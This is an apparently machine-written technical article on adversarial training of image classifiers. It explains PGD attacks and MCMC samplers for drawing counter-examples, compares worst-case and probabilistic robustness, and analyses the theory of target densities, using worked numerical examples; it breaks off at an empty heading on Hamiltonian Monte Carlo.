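# Training neural networks on adversarial counter-examples drawn by sampling

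## Adversarial training, gradient attacks and Markov chain sampling

Adversarial training makes a neural network more reliable by training it on inputs altered to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take in the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Such a network can label ordinary pictures almost perfectly and still mislabel one that has been changed by amounts too small to see. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, a review by Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), reproduces the best-known case, in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda changes the network's label to "gibbon". The review also reports that imperceptible changes can defeat a well-trained classifier on almost every image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Adversarial training has outlasted many other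 defences, and Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, still counts it among the most effective.

Adversarial training needs a steady supply of altered inputs. These usually come from gradient ascent, which changes an input in small steps that increase the network's error. The alternative is to draw them at random from a probability distribution that favours damaging inputs, and the standard tool for this is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC).

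### Counter-examples, perturbation sets and two kinds of accuracy

A counter-example is an input that differs from a correctly labelled input only by allowed changes and that the network gets wrong. The term comes from formal verification, where engineers try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a region, and a single violating input refutes the claim. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft, where a counter-example is a combination of positions and speeds for which the chosen turn violates a safety property. The paper treats misclassified images as a special case of counter-examples. Machine-learning researchers call a counter-example an adversarial example when the allowed changes are small.

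The researcher has to choose the perturbation set, which is the set of allowed changes to an input. A common choice for images lets each pixel change by at most 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which set the pattern for most later work, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used limits of this type as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person" and said that better notions of similarity were still needed. A claim of robustness holds only for the perturbation set used, so a network that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail on the same picture rotated by a few degrees.

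Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a named attack with a named perturbation set. The definition includes the attack because an attack can miss counter-examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the share of inputs that have none. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, reached 46% against the strongest attacks in their tests and 64% against weaker attacks made without direct access to the network.

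Published figures have often turned out too high for this reason. According to lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, a leading machine-learning conference accepted nine papers on empirical defences in 2018, and other researchers had broken seven of them before the conference took place. Researchers broke another thirteen published defences in 2020.

### The min-max problem and one step of PGD

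Training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, so as to lower a loss L. The loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the right label. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training data. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average. For each input x with label y, the attacker picks the perturbation δ from the perturbation set S that raises the loss most, and training then looks for the weights that do best against those choices:

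min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds an attack on a fixed network, and the outer minimisation trains the network to withstand it. If the outer problem reached a value near zero, the loss would be small for every perturbation in S, so none would do harm. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. The attack finds a perturbed version of each input in a batch, and the training algorithm takes one step on the weights using those versions as the data. The attack on the next batch then uses the updated network.

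The cheapest attack takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel the direction and the rate in which a small change would raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack, repeats smaller steps of the same kind. (The name refers to descent on the negative of the loss; on the loss itself the method climbs.) One update reads

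δ ← Π [ δ + α · sign( gradient of L with respect to δ ) ]

where α is the step size and Π the projection back into the perturbation set.

An attack with a limit of 8/255 and a step of 2/255 might already have brightened a pixel by 7/255. If the gradient at this pixel is +0.03, the update uses only its sign and brightens the pixel by another 2/255. The total change is then 9/255, which is over the limit, so the projection cuts it back to 8/255. If the gradient at a neighbouring pixel is −0.0004, that pixel darkens by the full 2/255, although the loss hardly depends on it. The attack updates all pixels at once, computes a new gradient at the resulting image, and repeats. Implementations usually start from a random point in the perturbation set.

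### Why gradient ascent can miss the worst case

Gradient ascent is guaranteed to reach the global maximum of the loss only if there are no lower local maxima where it can get stuck, as when the loss is concave in the input. For some simple models, the maximum can be found exactly. Sabelli shows that when a model depends on the input through a single weighted sum, the attacker's search over all directions of change reduces to a search over one number between −1 and 1. For convex losses the maximum is at one of the two ends, so finding the worst case takes one comparison.

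Deep networks offer no such shortcut. Their loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and the starting point determines which one a gradient attack climbs toward. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) points out that the continuous-time version of PGD can also stop at a saddle point, where the loss is level but rises in some directions and falls in others, because it cannot tell one from a local maximum. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, conclude that gradient attacks carry no guarantee of finding even a near-optimal perturbation. They add that ordinary training can adjust a vast number of weights, and this excess freedom seems to make its loss landscape benign, whereas an attack can adjust only the pixels of one image.

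Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The values clustered tightly, with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set. PGD therefore reaches many separate maxima of roughly equal height. Mądry and colleagues concede that isolated and much higher maxima could exist, and the experiment provides little evidence about regions that PGD does not reach.

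If nearly every PGD run ends at about the same loss, a better search for the highest maximum has little to gain, which is a strong argument against sampling. The distance between the maxima favours sampling more, because one run of PGD returns one point, and a weight update based on that point does not use the others. Random starts reduce this advantage, because PGD will tend to reach a different maximum each time the same image recurs in training. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether sampled points add anything beyond what random restarts already supply.

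### Drawing perturbations with a Markov chain

A sampler draws perturbations from a probability distribution over all of them. Training then lowers the average loss over these draws instead of the loss at a single perturbation assumed to be the worst.

Uniform sampling, in which every permitted perturbation is equally likely, wastes most of its draws. Webb and colleagues note that violations are typically so rare that plain random sampling would need an impractical number of trials. If one perturbation in a million fools the network, a tester must run the network a million times, on average, to find one. A useful sampler has to favour damaging perturbations, so it uses a target density, a function that assigns more probability to perturbations with higher loss. One such function is exp(c × loss), where c is a positive constant. With c = 5, it makes a perturbation with loss 1.0 exp(2), or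 about 7.4, times as probable as one with loss 0.6. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) combines this function with a second factor that keeps perturbations small.

Sampling from such a density is harder than writing it down. Turning exp(5 × loss) into probabilities means dividing it by its total over the whole perturbation set. Nobody can compute that total for a deep network, since even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers that can vary.

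MCMC avoids this obstacle by using a random walk. The walk starts at some perturbation and makes a long series of moves, each depending only on its current position, which makes it a Markov chain. If the moves follow certain rules, then in the long run the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the target density. The perturbations it visits can then serve as draws.

The best-known rule is the Metropolis–Hastings step, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, set out for adversarial examples. From the current perturbation, the algorithm proposes a new one, for instance by adding a little random noise. It then accepts the proposal with probability

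min( 1, [p(new) × q(current given new)] / [p(current) × q(new given current)] )

Here p is the target density, and q is the probability of proposing one point from the other. If the proposal is symmetric, meaning a move and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the two q terms cancel, leaving the ratio of densities. The normalizing constant, which can't be computed, also cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Deciding whether to accept a move therefore requires only the loss at the current and proposed points.

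Suppose the chain is at a perturbation with loss 1.0 and a symmetric proposal suggests one with loss 0.6. Under the density proportional to exp(5 × loss), the ratio is exp(3) / exp(5) = exp(−2), or about 0.14. The algorithm draws a random number between 0 and 1 and moves if the number is below 0.14. Otherwise it stays and counts the current point again. For the reverse move, from 0.6 to 1.0, the ratio is about 7.4, so the acceptance probability is min(1, 7.4) = 1 and the chain always moves. PGD, by contrast, takes only steps meant to raise the loss.

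The two probabilities preserve the target density. Once many chains have settled into that density, 7.4 of them are at the higher point for every one at the lower. When the downward move is proposed, 14% of the 7.4 take it, which is about one chain. When the upward move is proposed, the one chain at the lower point always takes it. Equal numbers therefore move in each direction, so the ratio stays at 7.4 to one.

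If the loss is cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the right label), a loss of 1.0 means a probability of 0.37 and a loss of 0.6 means a probability of 0.55. With only two classes, the network is right when this probability is above 0.5, so the chain in this example has a 14% chance of stepping from a counter-example to a picture that the network gets right. Draws from a density like this are mostly high-loss inputs, and some are not counter-examples.

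A chain can leave one peak and find another because it sometimes accepts a drop in loss. Large drops are rarely accepted. At c = 5, the chain accepts a direct drop of 2.0 about once in 22,000 attempts, and a crossing in small steps has to pass through points that are just as improbable. A small c makes crossings easy but spreads the draws over harmless perturbations, while a very large c leaves a random search that almost never accepts a drop in loss. The chain also draws points in the correct proportions only in the long run. Early draws still reflect the starting point, and successive draws resemble each other. Wang and colleagues name slow convergence as the chief weakness of simple random-walk chains.

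### Optimisers, samplers and the use of gradients

Many of the samplers in this field follow gradients, so using gradients does not distinguish optimisation from sampling.

| Procedure | Uses the gradient with respect to the input? | Returns | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient optimiser | Yes | One high-loss input per run | One-step gradient sign attack, PGD |
| Gradient-based sampler | Yes | Draws from a target density | Langevin sampling, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) |
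| Gradient-free sampler | No | Draws from a target density | Random-walk Metropolis–Hastings |

Langevin sampling adds random noise to each gradient step, and HMC proposes distant moves by simulating a particle with momentum. Both use the gradient to reach probable regions sooner than proposals made without it. Random-walk Metropolis–Hastings, used in the worked example above, evaluates only the loss. Some attacks also use no gradients, but they are not samplers because they search for a single bad input by querying the network's outputs.

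The distinction between optimisers and samplers is less sharp than it appears in the table. Robey and colleagues present PGD as a special case of their Langevin method, and Wang and colleagues make a similar claim for PGD and HMC. PGD with a random start produces random outputs, so it can be said to draw from an implicit distribution, but nobody chose that distribution or can write it down. A sampler in the full sense has a stated density and an update rule that provably converges to it. Chains run during training have to be short, so they may be closer to noisy PGD than to the textbook procedure.

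Wang and colleagues object that most attacks return a single adversarial example, which shows little of the full collection. They expect a varied set to test an unknown system more completely and to make a network trained on it more robust. Advocates of sampling also hope for coverage, meaning that the draws would represent the whole region of damaging inputs in its true proportions. A varied set may still lack coverage, since fifty very different counter-examples may all miss a region where many more lie. Neither variety nor coverage is enough to show that a training method improves robustness. Its networks must resist attacks better than networks trained with PGD and a few random restarts, with the same amount of computation.

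The remaining hope for sampling lies in cases where no gradient is available, either because the change to the input is not smooth or because the tester cannot see inside the system. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) use HMC where the loss is differentiable in the perturbation and note that random-walk Metropolis can be used where it is not. The method of Webb and colleagues needs only the network's outputs and also produces a varied set of violating inputs. They suggested in 2018, but did not demonstrate, that these inputs "could, in theory, be used to perform robust learning".

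### Worst-case robustness and probabilistic robustness

Whether sampling helps depends partly on how robustness is defined. A network is worst-case robust at an input if it gives the right answer for every perturbation in the set, so a single counter-example rules this out, however hard it is to find. Training with the min-max objective is meant to achieve this kind of robustness, and robust accuracy is an estimate of the fraction of inputs that have it.

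Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the network answers correctly on a given input when the perturbation is drawn from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise within the perturbation set. Averaging this probability over inputs gives a figure for the network. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, count an input as a failure only if the share of perturbations that cause an error exceeds a set tolerance. Rice and colleagues define a range of measures that runs from the average loss over random perturbations to the maximum loss.

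Worst-case robust accuracy and probabilistic robustness can differ widely. Suppose a network classifies all of 100 test images correctly, and each image's perturbation set contains a million equally likely perturbations. For 90 of the images, ten of the million perturbations cause a wrong answer. For the other ten images, none do. A perfect attack would find a counter-example for each of the 90, so the worst-case robust accuracy is 10%. The probabilistic robustness is 99.9991%. A tester who tried 1,000 random perturbations on every image would expect to find a counter-example for about one of the 100 images.

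If further training cuts the harmful perturbations from ten per image to one, probabilistic robustness improves, since nine tenths of the failures have gone, but worst-case robustness does not change. The two measures can also rank two networks differently. Another network might have no counter-examples on 80 images and fail on half of all perturbations for the remaining 20, which gives 80% on the worst-case measure and only 90% on the probabilistic one. The first pattern, in which each image has only a few harmful perturbations, may be realistic. Robey and colleagues, in the 2022 paper, cite theoretical and empirical work suggesting that regions of small volume account for the prevalence of adversarial examples.

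Supporters of the probabilistic measure, including Zhao (2025) in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, consider it the more practical of the two. Webb and colleagues argue that most applications tolerate some risk, and that a manufacturer deciding whether to put a vehicle on the road needs to know how often its network fails, because a perfect one is almost certainly out of reach. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reason similarly in *PRBench*, a benchmark that scores networks on both measures. The argument is persuasive for sensor noise, weather and other disturbances that nobody aims at the network. It is much weaker against an opponent who searches for failures instead of drawing perturbations at random, because such an opponent can succeed even if only ten perturbations in a million cause a failure.

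A probabilistic score also depends on the distribution it is computed over, which usually differs from the one used to draw training inputs. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, for instance, draw training inputs from a density tilted towards high loss but define robustness under Gaussian noise without that tilt. A sampler can therefore be very good at finding rare failures that have almost no weight in the trained network's score.

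## Theory: which distribution the counter-examples should come from

A sampler needs a target density, and there is so far no reason to prefer exp(c × loss) to any other function that grows with the loss. In 2021, Robey and colleagues tried to settle the choice by deriving a density from the min-max problem itself. They rewrote the worst-case problem as a search over distributions of perturbations and found a formula for the best distribution. This result supports sampling less than it appears to, because the formula solves a smoothed version of the problem and the algorithm they built on it uses a simpler density.

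### Replacing the worst perturbation with a distribution

The derivation begins by removing the inner maximum. Each input x with label y gets a ceiling t(x, y), and the loss at every permitted perturbation must stay at or below it. The lowest such ceiling is the worst-case loss for that input, so minimising the average ceiling is the same as minimising the average worst-case loss. The new problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each permitted perturbation of each input.

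Lagrange multipliers turn these constraints into penalties. Each perturbation gets a non-negative weight, which multiplies the amount by which its loss exceeds the ceiling. The ceiling can take any value, so the problem has a finite answer only if the weights for one input exactly balance the ceiling's own coefficient in the objective. After rescaling, this means that the weights integrate to one. Non-negative weights that integrate to one form a probability density, written λ. Proposition 3.1 of the paper therefore states the worst-case problem as

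min over θ of max over λ of the average over (x, y) of [ average of L(θ, x + δ, y) for δ drawn from λ ]

The inner problem is now linear in λ, no matter how complicated the network is, because doubling a perturbation's probability doubles its contribution to the average.

The proposition assumes that the loss, raised to some power p greater than 1, has a finite integral. A bounded loss on a bounded set of inputs always meets this condition. The density λ must also have a finite integral when raised to the power q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so p = 2 gives q = 2. This second condition matters more because it allows only distributions with an ordinary density. A single point has no volume, so these distributions give it probability zero, which makes them non-atomic. The condition therefore rules out a distribution that always returns the same perturbation, because that perturbation would have probability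 1.

The problem over non-atomic distributions has the same optimal value as the worst-case problem, yet none of these distributions puts all its probability on the worst perturbation. Robey and colleagues' main conclusion is that finding that perturbation is therefore "not essential" to solving the problem. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), repeats the claim that adversarial training is equivalent to a problem over a specific non-atomic distribution.

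The conclusion is correct in a narrow sense, as a single-pixel example shows. Suppose the permitted change δ runs from 0 to 1 and the loss is 3δ, so the worst case is 3 at δ = 1. The average loss is 2.85 for uniform draws between 0.9 and 1, and 2.985 for uniform draws between 0.99 and 1. A density can bring the average arbitrarily close to 3 but never to 3 itself, because every density puts some probability below δ = 1. The "max over λ" in the proposition is therefore strictly a limit here. A density can attain the maximum only if the loss equals its highest value throughout a region with positive volume.

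Training can therefore use points other than the exact worst one, as long as they are close to it. With a deep network, the hard part is finding points that close, and the proposition doesn't show how to do this.

### The optimal density and the cap on concentration

Proposition 3.2 takes the case p = 2, in which the square of the loss has a finite integral, and gives the density explicitly:

λ*(δ) = max( 0, [ L(θ, x + δ, y) − μ ] / γ )

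The density is zero for perturbations whose loss is below the threshold μ, and it increases linearly with the loss above μ. The positive constant γ makes the density integrate to one. Both μ and γ depend on the input.

The proof assumes that a best density exists and that its square has a finite integral. It then requires the integral of λ² to be at most some number c. This integral measures how concentrated a density is, and equals 1/w for a uniform density on an interval of width w. The constraint makes the problem a convex quadratic programme, a standard type with a known solution. In that solution, γ is the multiplier for the bound c, and μ is the multiplier for the requirement that λ integrate to one.

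If a best density exists, a large enough cap doesn't change it. The single-pixel example has no best density, so the cap does affect the answer. For a cap c of at least 4/3, the best permitted density is zero up to δ = 1 − w, where w = 4/(3c), and then rises linearly. Its average loss is 3 − 4/(3c), which is 2.9 for a cap of 13.3 and 2.99 for a cap of 133, but no finite cap gives 3.

The same holds for any continuous loss that varies over an ordinary perturbation set such as a box or a ball. As long as γ is above zero, the formula gives some probability to perturbations whose loss lies between μ and the maximum, and these lower the average. The formula is thus the exact solution to a smoothed problem, which is to find the distribution with the highest average loss among those no more concentrated than c allows. Robey and colleagues note that as γ approaches zero, μ rises to the maximum loss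 and the density collapses onto the worst perturbation, a case they call under-smoothed. The theory does not determine how much smoothing is best for training.

### The density behind the algorithm

DALE (dual adversarial learning), the algorithm built on these propositions, sets μ to zero, which leaves a density proportional to the loss. It does this because the optimal density depends on μ and γ, which nobody knows in advance for each input, and γ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Sampling would be difficult even with both constants known, because the optimal density is zero wherever the loss is below μ, and a chain that starts there has no gradient of the log density to follow. Robey and colleagues call DALE's density over-smoothed and say it may not be optimal.

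With μ at zero, every perturbation with a positive loss can be drawn, including harmless ones. The density still belongs to the family in Proposition 3.2, so it is optimal for one particular cap, the integral of its square. In the single-pixel example, this cap is 4/3 and the average loss is 2, well below the worst case of 3. The equivalence with the worst-case problem does not hold for this density.

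For images the shortfall can be much larger. The average loss under a density proportional to the loss equals the mean squared loss divided by the mean loss, where both means are over uniform draws. If nearly all random perturbations of an image produce about the same loss, this ratio is barely above the plain mean. Rice and colleagues measured the loss of a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. Random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel gave an average loss of 0.733, while PGD found perturbations with an average loss of 1.411. For the random changes, averaging the tenth power of the loss and then taking the tenth root gave 0.734. The root mean square of the loss cannot exceed this tenth-power mean. So for an image with exactly these values, draws in proportion to the loss would have an average loss of at most 0.734² / 0.733, or 0.735, and would be almost indistinguishable from uniform noise. The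 published figures are averages over many images, so single images may behave differently.

DALE's updates contain very little noise, so its perturbations were not like this. A temperature T sets the amount of noise. In the textbook Langevin sampler, which uses Gaussian noise, the long-run density is proportional to loss^(1/T), so it is proportional to the loss itself only when T = 1. On CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues set the noise coefficient, √(2 × step size × T), to 0.0001 and reported that robustness began to degrade above that level. If the step size was 2/255, as in their PGD baseline, T would be about 0.0000006 and 1/T about 1.6 million. This estimate is rough, because DALE uses a different type of noise and takes the sign of the result, but it puts the algorithm very close to the limit T = 0, where DALE becomes PGD.

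The theory therefore describes a density near the random end of the range, while the experiments ran near the optimising end. Robey writes in the thesis that DALE performs similarly to the best earlier methods and sometimes better, but those results do not test the density proportional to the loss.

### Powers and exponentials of the loss

Other researchers chose a family of densities with an adjustable parameter, so that one formula covers the range from random noise to the worst case.

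Rice and colleagues use a density proportional to loss^t times a base density, which is the distribution of perturbations before any tilt towards high loss. At t = 0, this is the base density itself. At t = 1 with a uniform base, it is the density that Robey and colleagues call over-smoothed. As t grows, the probability concentrates around the highest-loss perturbations that the base density allows.

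Rice and colleagues use this density to compute a range of measures between the average and the maximum loss. Each measure is a q-norm, which is the q-th root of the average q-th power of the loss under the base density. Setting q = 1 gives the average loss, and infinite q gives the maximum. Plain random draws estimate the q-norm badly at large q because they miss the few very high losses that dominate it. Rice and colleagues instead raise t from 0 to q in equal steps, draw a perturbation from the density at each step, and take the geometric mean of the losses. This works because the logarithm of the density's normalising constant changes with t at a rate equal to the average log loss at that t. Integrating this rate from 0 to q and dividing by q gives the logarithm of the q-norm.

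On images, the measure approaches the worst case slowly as q grows. For a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the estimates were 0.453 at q = 1, 0.841 at q = 10, 2.718 at q = 100 and 4.991 at q = 1,000. PGD reached 18.142. If an image had these values and the estimate at q = 1,000 were accurate, perturbations with a loss above 15 could make up at most a fraction (4.991/15)^1000, or about 10^−478, of the perturbation set.

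A region with so little volume can still be wide. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a box that spans 70% of the permitted range for each one fills only about 10^−476 of the whole set. Gradient ascent can reach such a region in a few steps, but a sampler with a fixed density needs a very strong tilt to overcome the difference in volume.

The Gibbs density, named after a distribution in statistical physics, is the exponential form from the Metropolis–Hastings example. With the factor that keeps perturbations small, Zhang and colleagues write it as

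exp( c₂ × loss − c₁ × distance )

where the distance is measured from the original image. According to their account, Andi Zhang and others introduced a version in 2024 for targeted attacks, which aim at one chosen wrong label. That version favours a low loss with respect to the chosen label, whereas the 2026 version favours a high loss with respect to the right one. The distance in the 2026 version is the squared Euclidean distance, so the distance term alone amounts to Gaussian noise around the image. Zhang and colleagues prove that the loss term has a finite total over all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided the loss is continuous, and can therefore be turned into a probability density. (Their training method then gives the draws with the highest loss less weight, in order to improve a bound on probabilistic robustness.)

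At c₂ = 0 the draws are pure noise. If c₂ grows while c₁ stays fixed, they concentrate on the image with the highest loss in the pixel range, however far it is from the original. That image may look nothing like the original. To approach a sensible worst case, both constants have to grow in proportion. The draws then concentrate on the image that maximises c₂ × loss − c₁ × distance, which is what a conventional attack with a distance penalty searches for.

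### An example with four perturbations

Suppose an image has only four permitted perturbations, all equally likely under the base density, with losses of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 3. Under a density proportional to the loss, the perturbation with loss 3 has probability 3/4.6, or 65%, and the average loss of the draws is (0.01 + 0.25 + 1 + 9) / 4.6, or about 2.23. The table gives the same calculation for other densities. Its last column gives the quantity that training on the draws lowers.

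| Target density | Probability of the worst perturbation | Average loss of the draws | Quantity that training lowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 1.15 | Mean loss: 1.15 |
| Proportional to loss | 65% | 2.23 | Root mean square of the loss: 1.60 |
| Proportional to loss² | 88% | 2.74 | Cube root of the mean cubed loss: 1.92 |
| exp(loss) | 79% | 2.50 | Log of the mean of exp(loss): 1.85 |
| exp(2 × loss) | 97% | 2.94 | Half the log of the mean of exp(2 × loss): 2.32 |
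| Worst perturbation only | 100% | 3 | Maximum loss: 3 |

The last two columns differ because the target density depends on the network. A weight update lowers the loss on the drawn perturbations, treating them as fixed, but it also changes the density they were drawn from. The updates minimise the function whose gradient they follow. The gradient of loss² is 2 × loss × (gradient of the loss), so training on perturbations drawn in proportion to the loss lowers the mean squared loss. Similarly, training on draws with density proportional to loss^t lowers the mean of loss^(t+1), and training on draws with density proportional to exp(c × loss) lowers the logarithm of the mean of exp(c × loss). This reasoning applies to one image at a time and assumes exact draws.

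The choice of density can change which of two networks training favors. A second network whose loss is 2 on all four perturbations is better in the worst case than the network above, with a maximum loss of 2 against 3. The second network scores 2 under all three densities considered here. Training on draws in proportion to the loss would still favor the first network, which scores 1.60, and so would training with exp(loss), where it scores 1.85. With exp(2 × loss) the first network scores 2.32, so training would favor the second.

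Unlike a continuous set, the finite set here allows single perturbations to have positive probability. The restriction to non-atomic distributions therefore no longer applies to the density from Proposition 3.2. With μ = 0.5, only the two perturbations with the highest losses are drawn, with probabilities of 1/6 and 5/6, and the average loss is 2.67. With μ = 1, only the worst perturbation is drawn, and the average loss is exactly 3.

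Powers and exponentials also respond differently as the network improves. If training cuts all four losses to a tenth, a density proportional to the loss still gives the worst perturbation 65% of the probability. With a density proportional to exp(loss), its share falls from 79% to 30%, close to the 25% it would get under uniform sampling. A Gibbs sampler with a fixed constant therefore gets closer to sampling random noise as training succeeds, unless someone raises the constant.

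### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation, an older method, handles uncertainty about data by training a model on the worst-case distribution within some distance of a reference distribution, usually the observed data. Robey and colleagues list it as a special case of Proposition 3.1, but the part of their appendix on fixed distributions works out only the case of data augmentation, where perturbations come from a distribution chosen in advance.

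The link to distributionally robust optimization is nevertheless easy to make if the reference distribution is the base density over perturbations of a single input. Capping the integral of λ² is the same as capping the chi-squared divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) from the uniform distribution. Proposition 3.2 therefore solves a distributionally robust problem for each input separately.

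Exponential densities come from a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, used as a penalty instead of a cap. The attacker then chooses λ to maximise

average loss under λ − (1/c) × KL divergence of λ from the base density

With a uniform base, the KL divergence equals a constant minus the entropy of λ, hence the name entropy-regularised. The solution is proportional to the base density times exp(c × loss). The maximum is (1/c) times the logarithm of the mean of exp(c × loss), the same quantity as in the table. In the four-perturbation example with c = 1, sampling in proportion to exp(loss) gives an average loss of 2.50 minus a penalty of 0.65, or 1.85. Always choosing the worst perturbation gives 3 minus a penalty of log 4, or 1.61, and uniform sampling gives 1.15 with no penalty. If the loss is replaced by its logarithm, the solution is the power density of Rice and colleagues,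 and the maximum is the logarithm of their q-norm.

All of these densities thus solve the same kind of problem, with different penalties for concentration. The min-max problem has no such penalty, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Picking a density and its parameter means choosing a definition of robustness between the average case and the worst case. That choice can be sensible, but it needs a justification from the application.

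### Mixed strategies for the attacker

Game theory offers another reason to use a distribution. In the game between an attacker and a classifier, a pure strategy is a definite choice and a mixed strategy is a random choice with chosen probabilities. Randomising does not help the attacker against a fixed classifier, because an average of losses cannot exceed the largest of them. Proposition 3.1 is essentially this fact for densities.

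Randomising helps an attacker who has to commit before the trainer chooses a classifier. Suppose classifier A has a loss of 0 on one perturbation and 1 on another, and classifier B has the reverse. If the attacker commits to a single perturbation, the trainer can pick the classifier that has a loss of 0 on it. If the attacker chooses between the two at random with equal probability, both classifiers have an average loss of 0.5.

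Training has some of this structure, since each weight update responds to perturbations that have already been chosen. An update against one perturbation may move the network towards A, the next attack then exploits A's weakness and moves it towards B, and so on. Training on both perturbations at once removes this cause of switching and, if the network has enough capacity, directly teaches it to handle both. This is a reason to use several different perturbations per update, but they need not come from MCMC, since PGD from several random starts also supplies them.

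A mixed strategy in training also does not protect the finished network from an attacker who moves last. If A and B are the only classifiers available, an attacker who knows which one is in use can always cause a loss of 1. The average loss would fall to 0.5 only if the defender chose between them at random after the attacker had committed. Rice and colleagues suggest that a 2021 paper by Meunier and others on mixed equilibria in the adversarial-examples game could be read as an interpolation between random and adversarial noise.

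### Convergence for convex models and deep networks

Robey and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent reaches the optimum with probability one if the loss is convex in the weights, as in logistic regression, and the gradients computed from the sampled perturbations are correct on average. DALE's gradients are biased because it omits the Metropolis–Hastings step that would make the draws exact. If the bias is small, training can still converge to a neighbourhood of the optimum.

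The available result on keeping the bias small in Langevin sampling without an accept-or-reject step requires a log-concave target density, meaning that the density's logarithm is a concave function of the perturbation. Such a density cannot have separate peaks. For logistic regression with two classes, a density proportional to the loss, or to any positive power of it, is log-concave. The density exp(c × loss) is not, because its logarithm, c × loss, is convex in the perturbation for this model. A strong enough penalty on squared distance makes the logarithm concave again, but it also weakens the attack.

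An accept-or-reject step removes the bias, but proofs about speed still require log-concavity. Srinivasan, Wibisono and Wilson (2023), in *Fast sampling from constrained spaces using the Metropolis-adjusted Mirror Langevin algorithm*, add such a step to a Langevin method for bounded convex sets and prove an upper limit on the number of iterations the chain needs to come close to its target. Their proof requires the density to be log-concave, meaning that its negative logarithm is convex, and the negative logarithm must also satisfy smoothness conditions.

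Weaker guarantees hold without concavity. *Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (2024) trains networks to solve differential equations, using a Metropolis–Hastings chain to draw training points from a density proportional to the loss. The paper notes in its appendix that sampling from a bounded domain satisfies sufficient conditions for uniform ergodicity, so the chain approaches its target at a geometric rate from any starting point. That rate depends on the size of the proposed moves and can be extremely slow.

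Deep networks fail both conditions. Their loss is not convex in the weights, and Robey and colleagues acknowledge that the theory for this case is less developed. They rely instead on the benign loss landscape of large networks. For sampling, their appendix gives the softmax output of a convolutional network (the probabilities it assigns to the labels) as an example of a log-concave function. Softmax is log-concave in the network's final scores, but the sampler moves through pixel values, and the scores are a complicated function of those. A log-concave density cannot have the many separate maxima that Mądry and colleagues found.

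Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem that Langevin dynamics converges to the Gibbs density in the long run, but chains in training are short. Robey and colleagues tried chains of 1 to 20 steps per input.

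## How the samplers draw counter-examples, step by step

A Markov chain converges to its target density only if its update rule meets certain conditions, and some of the samplers proposed for adversarial training do not meet them. Rice and colleagues use standard forms of random-walk Metropolis–Hastings and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The DALE algorithm of Robey and colleagues drops the accept-or-reject test. HMCAM (HMC with Accumulated Momentum), a 2020 attack by Wang and colleagues, keeps a test but changes nearly all the rest of the update rule.

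### Random-walk Metropolis–Hastings

Rice and colleagues used random-walk Metropolis–Hastings for flips, rotations, rescalings and crops of CIFAR-10 pictures, where HMC would have no gradient to follow. The chain moves through five settings: a horizontal flip, an angle between −10 and 10 degrees, a scale factor between 0.9 and 1.1, and crops of 0 to 4 pixels in each of two directions. A proposal flips the picture with probability 0.5 and makes random changes to the other settings, typically of a few degrees for the angle. The network then evaluates the transformed picture. Under a density proportional to loss^t, the chain accepts the proposal with probability

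min( 1, [new loss / current loss]^t )

If the new loss is 1% lower than the current one, the chain accepts the proposal about 90% of the time at t = 10, but only once in 23,000 attempts at t = 1,000.

The simplest way to keep such a chain inside the perturbation set is to reject every proposal outside it, where the target density is zero. This works well with five settings but very badly with thousands of pixel values. Suppose the loss is flat and each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture receives Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1% of its permitted range. From a typical starting point, a single value stays in range 99.2% of the time, but all 3,072 do so only about twice in 100 billion proposals. With a standard deviation of 0.01%, the chain accepts 78% of its moves but needs roughly 100 million moves to cross the range. Changing a few pixels at a time or reflecting proposals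 at the boundary would reduce the rejections, but the moves would still not use the slope of the loss.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with leapfrog steps

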